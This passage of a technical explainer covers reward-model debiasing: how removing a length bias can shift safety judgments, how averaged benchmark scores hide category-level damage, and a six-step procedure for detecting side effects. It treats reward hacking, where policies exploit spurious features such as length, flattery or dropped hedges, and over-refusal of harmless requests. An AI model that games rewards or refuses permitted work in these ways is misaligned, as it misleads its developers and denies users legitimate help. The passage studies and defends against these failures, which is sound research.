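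A better test was to copy the activations of the shared neurons from a single-objective model into a combined one. On safety tests, copying from the helpfulness model and copying from the harmlessness model tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. The agreement score was −0.50, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same), compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the score was close to zero. The safety result is some evidence of conflict, although it covers only eight kinds of test.

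These models scored between 27% and 33% on RewardBench 2's Factuality category, where guessing would score 25%, so they were too weak to reveal much about honesty. Larger models may also have more room to represent the two objectives separately. The experiment suggests that an edit to neurons important for helpfulness could change safety judgments too, although it doesn't involve debiasing.

### What a separate safety model would protect

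A developer could avoid this kind of interference by training separate models for helpfulness and safety and adding their scores. Removing a length preference from the helpfulness model would then not change any safety score. The combined ranking could still change, because the helpfulness model also scores refusals.

Suppose that, on a harmless request, the helpfulness model gives a helpful answer 1.2 more points for length than it gives a refusal, as in the earlier example. If the helpful answer's total score is 0.8 points higher than the refusal's, removing the credit for length would put it 0.4 points behind. The system would then prefer the refusal, even though the safety model had not changed.

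Separate scores would make the cause easier to find, and the developer could then give helpfulness more weight. But that would also raise the scores of helpful answers to dangerous requests. Changing the weights can have other side effects, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment with relevance.

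## How to test a debiased reward model for side effects

A debiased reward model can get much worse in one category while its average benchmark accuracy hardly changes. Developers usually check the model by comparing this average before and after debiasing, so they can wrongly conclude that debiasing did no damage. A fixed test set also doesn't show which answers a policy trained with the reward model will learn to write.

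### What an average can hide

Fein and colleagues set out to show that debiasing lowers accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than 5 percentage points, averaged over the whole benchmark and five reward models. RewardBench 2 has six categories. If they count equally, accuracy on Safety could fall by almost 30 points, with no change elsewhere, and the average would still fall by less than 5. Safety could fall even further if another category improved.

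Erasing length lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's average by only 1.9 points, but a fall of about 11 points in a single category would be enough to cause that. Averaging over five models makes such a fall even harder to see, because one model's result in one category counts for only a thirtieth of the average.

Fein and colleagues chose a 5-point margin because that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The difference between good reward models has little to do with how many new errors a developer can accept. A developer could instead set a separate margin for each category, based on how serious the errors are. For example, they might tolerate a 3-point loss in Focus, which checks whether answers stay on topic, but only a 1-point loss on requests for dangerous content.

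### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Measuring margins separately for each category would reveal a collapse in one of them, but it can't predict what a policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, debiasing step and fixed test set can lead to success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting policy.

The proof uses the simplified three-feature model described earlier. The score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, true reward depends only on quality, and the debiasing removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. The table shows results with β set to 2 for four starting policies that differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality in their answers.

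| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Success with redirection |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.05 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

Every test result is identical in all four rows because the reward model and the test answers are the same. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because that doesn't show how length relates to confidence and quality in the answers the policy tends to write. Adding a category for flattery, or asking the reward model to choose among four answers instead of two, would make the fixed test set larger without supplying that information.

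The theorem shows that all these outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs. The same debiasing will probably have similar effects on two starting policies that write similar answers.

If the test answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the optimal policy would write by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). This works poorly when β is small. At a β of 0.05, an answer that scores 1 point above another gets about 485 million times as much weight, so the estimate may depend on one or two answers.

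### Which extra measurements are enough

According to a companion theorem, a developer would also need to optimise one policy with the original reward model and another with the debiased one, then collect answers from both. The developer can then identify the outcome by checking whether true quality rose or fell between the two sets of answers, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

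The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these two comparisons. The result is mainly useful as a list of what to record, and it has several limits:

- It covers only the features that someone measured. A policy with stable length, confidence and flattery could still have started to invent quotations.
- It requires a measure of true quality. Maths problems have known answers, but open-ended advice needs human raters or a language model as judge. A judge that applies the same criteria as the reward model is likely to share its mistakes.
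- It uses averages. Suppose a policy hedges in 30% of its answers, mostly the wrong ones. If training moved those hedges to correct answers, the average would still be 30%.

Real measurements are also noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a chosen margin of error. They don't adjust this margin for the number of features, so with five independent features and 95% intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. They accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution.

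### How well benchmarks predict policies

A reward model's benchmark accuracy still gives some information about the policies it will produce. The most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues cite is by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They optimised policies with each model and measured regret, the shortfall in true reward, using the other reward models in turn as the standard of quality. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results from best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those from PPO. A moderate KL penalty raised the PPO correlation to 0.67.

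These correlations probably overstate how useful accuracy is for checking a debiased model, because Wen and colleagues deliberately created reward models of very different quality, whereas a debiased model often scores within a point or two of the original. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to substantially different regret. Testing more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

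Two smaller experiments provide similar evidence. Ivison and colleagues (2024) used four reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average results, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. But these averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

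In the other experiment, Shen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that wrote *Loose lips sink ships*, trained their reward model further on contrasting instructions. This changed its accuracy by at most 1 point, but human raters found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the original.

Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on different base models could score similarly on RewardBench but differ systematically in the values they rewarded. For example, some gave more weight to agency (independence and achievement) and others to communion (care and relationships). A developer who replaces the base model while retraining against length bias could therefore change the policy's values without changing the reward model's benchmark score.

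### What published work reports

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on debiasing and found none that reported enough to certify that debiasing had succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, including the erasure method of Fein and colleagues, comes from the survey team's own retests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect of debiasing on a policy's true quality.

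None of the 30 measured how confident the policies' answers were, even though a length penalty rewards a policy for leaving out hedges. Srivastava and colleagues came closer than most by reporting answer length and refusals of harmless requests.

Most of the surveyed works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard, and some had other aims, so the survey doesn't show that most debiasing methods fail. The twelve with better policies may well include real successes. The survey's own GRPO experiment tracks confidence and agreement but uses only one starting policy, so it doesn't meet all of the survey's recommendations either.

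### Step 1: accuracy by category

The procedure below has six steps. The first four only require scoring existing answers, so they take little compute and can reveal a bad debiasing method early. A reward model that passes them still needs the last two, which involve new answers from a policy.

The developer should first compare the original and debiased models on the same prompts, separately for each category. They should split the safety prompts into requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. RewardBench 2 can't provide this split, because a refusal is always the right choice in its Safety category, so the developer also needs a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. They should then divide each group by whether the better answer is longer or shorter.

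The confidence intervals should be paired, meaning that they use only the prompts on which the two models disagree. Suppose that a category has 450 prompts. Debiasing makes the model wrong on 29 it used to get right, and right on 11 it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The standard error of the change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(29+11) - (29-11)^2/450}}{450} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the change runs from −6.7 to −1.3 points, so the loss is probably real. If the developer treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of prompts, the interval would run from −8.2 to +0.2, and they might dismiss the loss as noise.

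A category passes only if the whole interval lies within its margin. In this example the model fails a 5-point margin, even though the estimated loss is 4 points. Intervals for small categories are too wide for strict margins. RewardBench 2, for example, has 183 maths prompts. If debiasing corrected the result on 9 of them and made it wrong on 9 others, the estimated change would be zero, but the interval would still extend about 4.5 points either way.

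The clearest bad result is a category that fails its margin. Another is a gain on requests the model should refuse with a similar loss on requests it should answer, which suggests a general shift towards refusing.

Accuracy changes only when a ranking reverses, so it can miss a large drop in the margin by which a model prefers the right answer. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the preferred answer, which is more sensitive. They designed their test to check whether typos, format changes and similar disturbances weaken a reward model's judgments, but it can also compare two models on the same pairs.

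For each pair, the developer subtracts the debiased model's probability from the original's. If debiasing had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The developer therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Zang and colleagues report a problem only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They measure the size of the drop by dividing the average drop by the standard deviation of the differences.

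Zang and colleagues run the test in ten scenarios. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so they use a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems reported. Someone testing many categories of prompts would need a similar correction.

Before using this test on a debiased model, the developer should rescale the scores. Halving every score changes no rankings, but it turns a 2-point lead into a 1-point lead and cuts the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 88% to 73%. The developer should also run the test within each category, which makes it less likely to understate severe damage to a few pairs. If 5% of pairs lose 80 percentage points and the rest don't change, the effect size is only about 0.23, which researchers usually consider small.

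### Step 2: pairs that differ in one property

Matched pairs of answers help to show why results in a category changed. The two answers in each pair should differ only in whether they refuse, hedge or give the correct solution.

Refusals are hard to match in length with helpful answers because they are usually short. A developer can lengthen the refusals by adding a reason for refusing and a safe alternative, and condense the helpful answers to the same length. The table gives invented figures for harmless requests, each of which is the helpful answer's score minus the refusal's. The original reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 tokens, and A and B are two possible results of debiasing it.

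| Pair | Original | Debiased A | Debiased B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: helpful answer 350 tokens, refusal 50 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Matched: both 150 tokens | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

In model A, the helpful answer has lost only the 1.2 points that came from length, and its lead over the refusal is unchanged when both answers are equally long. In model B, the helpful answer has lost another 0.6 points even on these length-matched pairs, so the debiasing has also changed how the model scores refusals. B is the worse result, but A could still cause problems because a smaller lead is easier for other biases to reverse.

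The same test on dangerous requests shows whether the model now favors refusals in general. If refusals score 0.6 points higher after debiasing on both kinds of request, the model hasn't become better at telling them apart.

To test for side effects on hedging, the developer needs questions with known answers, sorted into those the reward model gets right and those it gets wrong. The result is bad if the model's preference for direct answers over hedged ones differs less between the two groups after debiasing than it did before.

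To test judgments of correctness, each problem should have four solutions: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong. If debiasing shrinks the correct solution's scoring lead over the wrong one even when both are short, it has damaged more than the model's treatment of length. The GSM8K test described earlier lacked the long wrong solution.

The main weakness of matched pairs is that rewriting an answer can change more than the intended feature. A language model that lengthens a refusal may also make it more polite, and the reward model may respond to the politeness instead of the length. Having the same language model rewrite both answers reduces the problem, and people should check a sample of the rewrites.

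### Step 3: regression on named features

A regression can examine many features at once in ordinary answers. The developer labels each answer for properties such as length and hedging, then estimates how many points each one contributes:

$$\text{score} = \text{prompt baseline} + b_1\,\text{length} + b_2\,\text{hedging} + b_3\,\text{refusal} + b_4\,\text{agreement} + b_5\,\text{correctness} + \text{remainder}$$

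*SEAL* (Revel et al., 2025) calls such coefficients feature imprints. Because each prompt has its own baseline, the regression compares answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N selection does. Fitting the same equation to the original and debiased scores shows which coefficients changed. After debiasing for length, b₁ should be closer to zero and the other coefficients should hardly change.

It would be a bad sign if the small bonus for hedging became a penalty, or if the coefficient for correctness fell relative to the others. If all the coefficients fell by the same proportion, that would suggest a change of scale instead.

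The regression should use different answers from those used to fit the correction. On the original answers, subtracting an estimated length term always leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the regression would show no side effects even if the correction caused them on other answers.

Regression also has trouble separating features that are strongly correlated. If refusing and being short have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of both coefficients are about 2.3 times as large as they would be without it. The matched pairs from the previous step are better for such cases. An average coefficient can also hide opposite effects, such as a bonus for length in maths and a penalty in medical advice, so the developer should repeat the regression for each topic.

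The list of features should include more than those the developer already suspects. Automated searches, like those in *RewardExplainer* and *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, can suggest others. Given the findings of Christian and colleagues, it also makes sense to include features that describe values.

### Step 4: the spread of the scores

The next check is to compare the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after debiasing. A smaller spread acts like a stronger KL penalty, so a policy trained on the debiased model could appear safer only because it learned less. In one Skywork model, erasing hedging narrowed the average score gap between good and bad answers by about three quarters. If all score differences shrank in proportion, this would have the same effect as making the KL coefficient β almost four times as large.

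Fein and colleagues regard a narrower gap as consistent with successful debiasing, because removing a spurious bonus should bring extreme scores closer to the rest. But the gap would also narrow if the model had become worse at recognising good answers.

Dividing the average lead of good answers over bad ones by the standard deviation of the leads helps to distinguish a change in the scores' scale from a loss of reliability. Suppose the average lead falls from 4 points to 2. If the standard deviation also falls from 4 to 2, the ratio is still 1, and rescaling would restore the original scores' effect on training. If the standard deviation stays at 4, the ratio drops to 0.5, which means the model separates good answers from bad ones less reliably, and rescaling can't fix that.

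Before the next step, the developer should rescale the debiased scores, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and then record the spread of the scores during training.

### Step 5: new answers from at least two policies

The fifth step is to measure how the debiased reward model changes a policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-N selection or a short training run. For each policy, the developer compares the answers obtained with the original and debiased reward models. The comparison should cover at least true quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Refusals of harmless requests are also worth measuring, because safety judgments are among the most likely to change when length changes.

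Best-of-N selection takes less compute because it requires no training. Both reward models can score the same 64 answers to each prompt, which allows a paired comparison. But always choosing the top answer is like training with almost no KL penalty. To imitate training more closely, the developer can pick answers at random with probabilities proportional to e^(score/β). With a β of 0.5, three answers that score 1, 0.5 and 0 would be picked about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This method approaches the optimal policy as the number of answers grows, although a small β again requires far too many answers.

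Training can reveal behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows, but its results vary more. The GRPO experiment described earlier gave a very wide interval for trivia accuracy even with four runs per setting. A developer with only two runs per setting would probably miss all but a severe drop in accuracy.

A single test of quality can also miss damage from debiasing. In that experiment, multiple-choice accuracy held steady while open-ended accuracy fell sharply. Length-adjusted win rates are still partly affected by length. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write answers of different lengths. A small change in win rate after length debiasing may therefore reflect only a change in answer length.

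The debiased model clearly fails if quality falls for either policy, though if quality rises for the other, the model may still be useful, but only with policies like that one. If quality improves but confidence or agreement also rises, the developer should treat that rise as a possible new bias. If nothing changes, the KL divergence between the policies shows whether debiasing affected them.

### Step 6: a range of strengths

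If quality falls, the developer should repeat the fifth step with weaker corrections. The table shows invented results for two reward models. A strength of 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction.

| Strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy accuracy, reward model C | 60% | 62% | 63% | 61% | 57% |
| Policy accuracy, reward model D | 60% | 59% | 57% | 54% | 50% |

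For C, the full correction is too strong, but half of it is better than none. For D, every correction does harm. Lamparth and colleagues take this as a sign that the debiasing removed information about quality.

The pattern has another possible explanation. In their own simplified model, it also appears when length is entirely spurious but the starting policy's longer answers happen to be better. Repeating the sweep with a second starting policy helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the decline occurs with only one policy, the cause is probably that policy's habits rather than the value of length in general.

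The developer should choose the best debiasing strength on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another, because picking the highest of five noisy results exaggerates the gain. The developer should also track confidence, agreement and refusals at every strength. Accuracy might peak at a strength of 0.5 while refusals of harmless requests rise steadily from 0.25. The best setting would then depend on how the developer weighs accuracy against those refusals.

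Lamparth and colleagues also advise fitting the correction on at least two collections of answers, such as one rated by people and one rated by a language model. Length may correlate with flattery in one collection but not in the other, so the two corrections can have different side effects. If one version improves the policy and the other harms it, the improvement is not good evidence that the method works.
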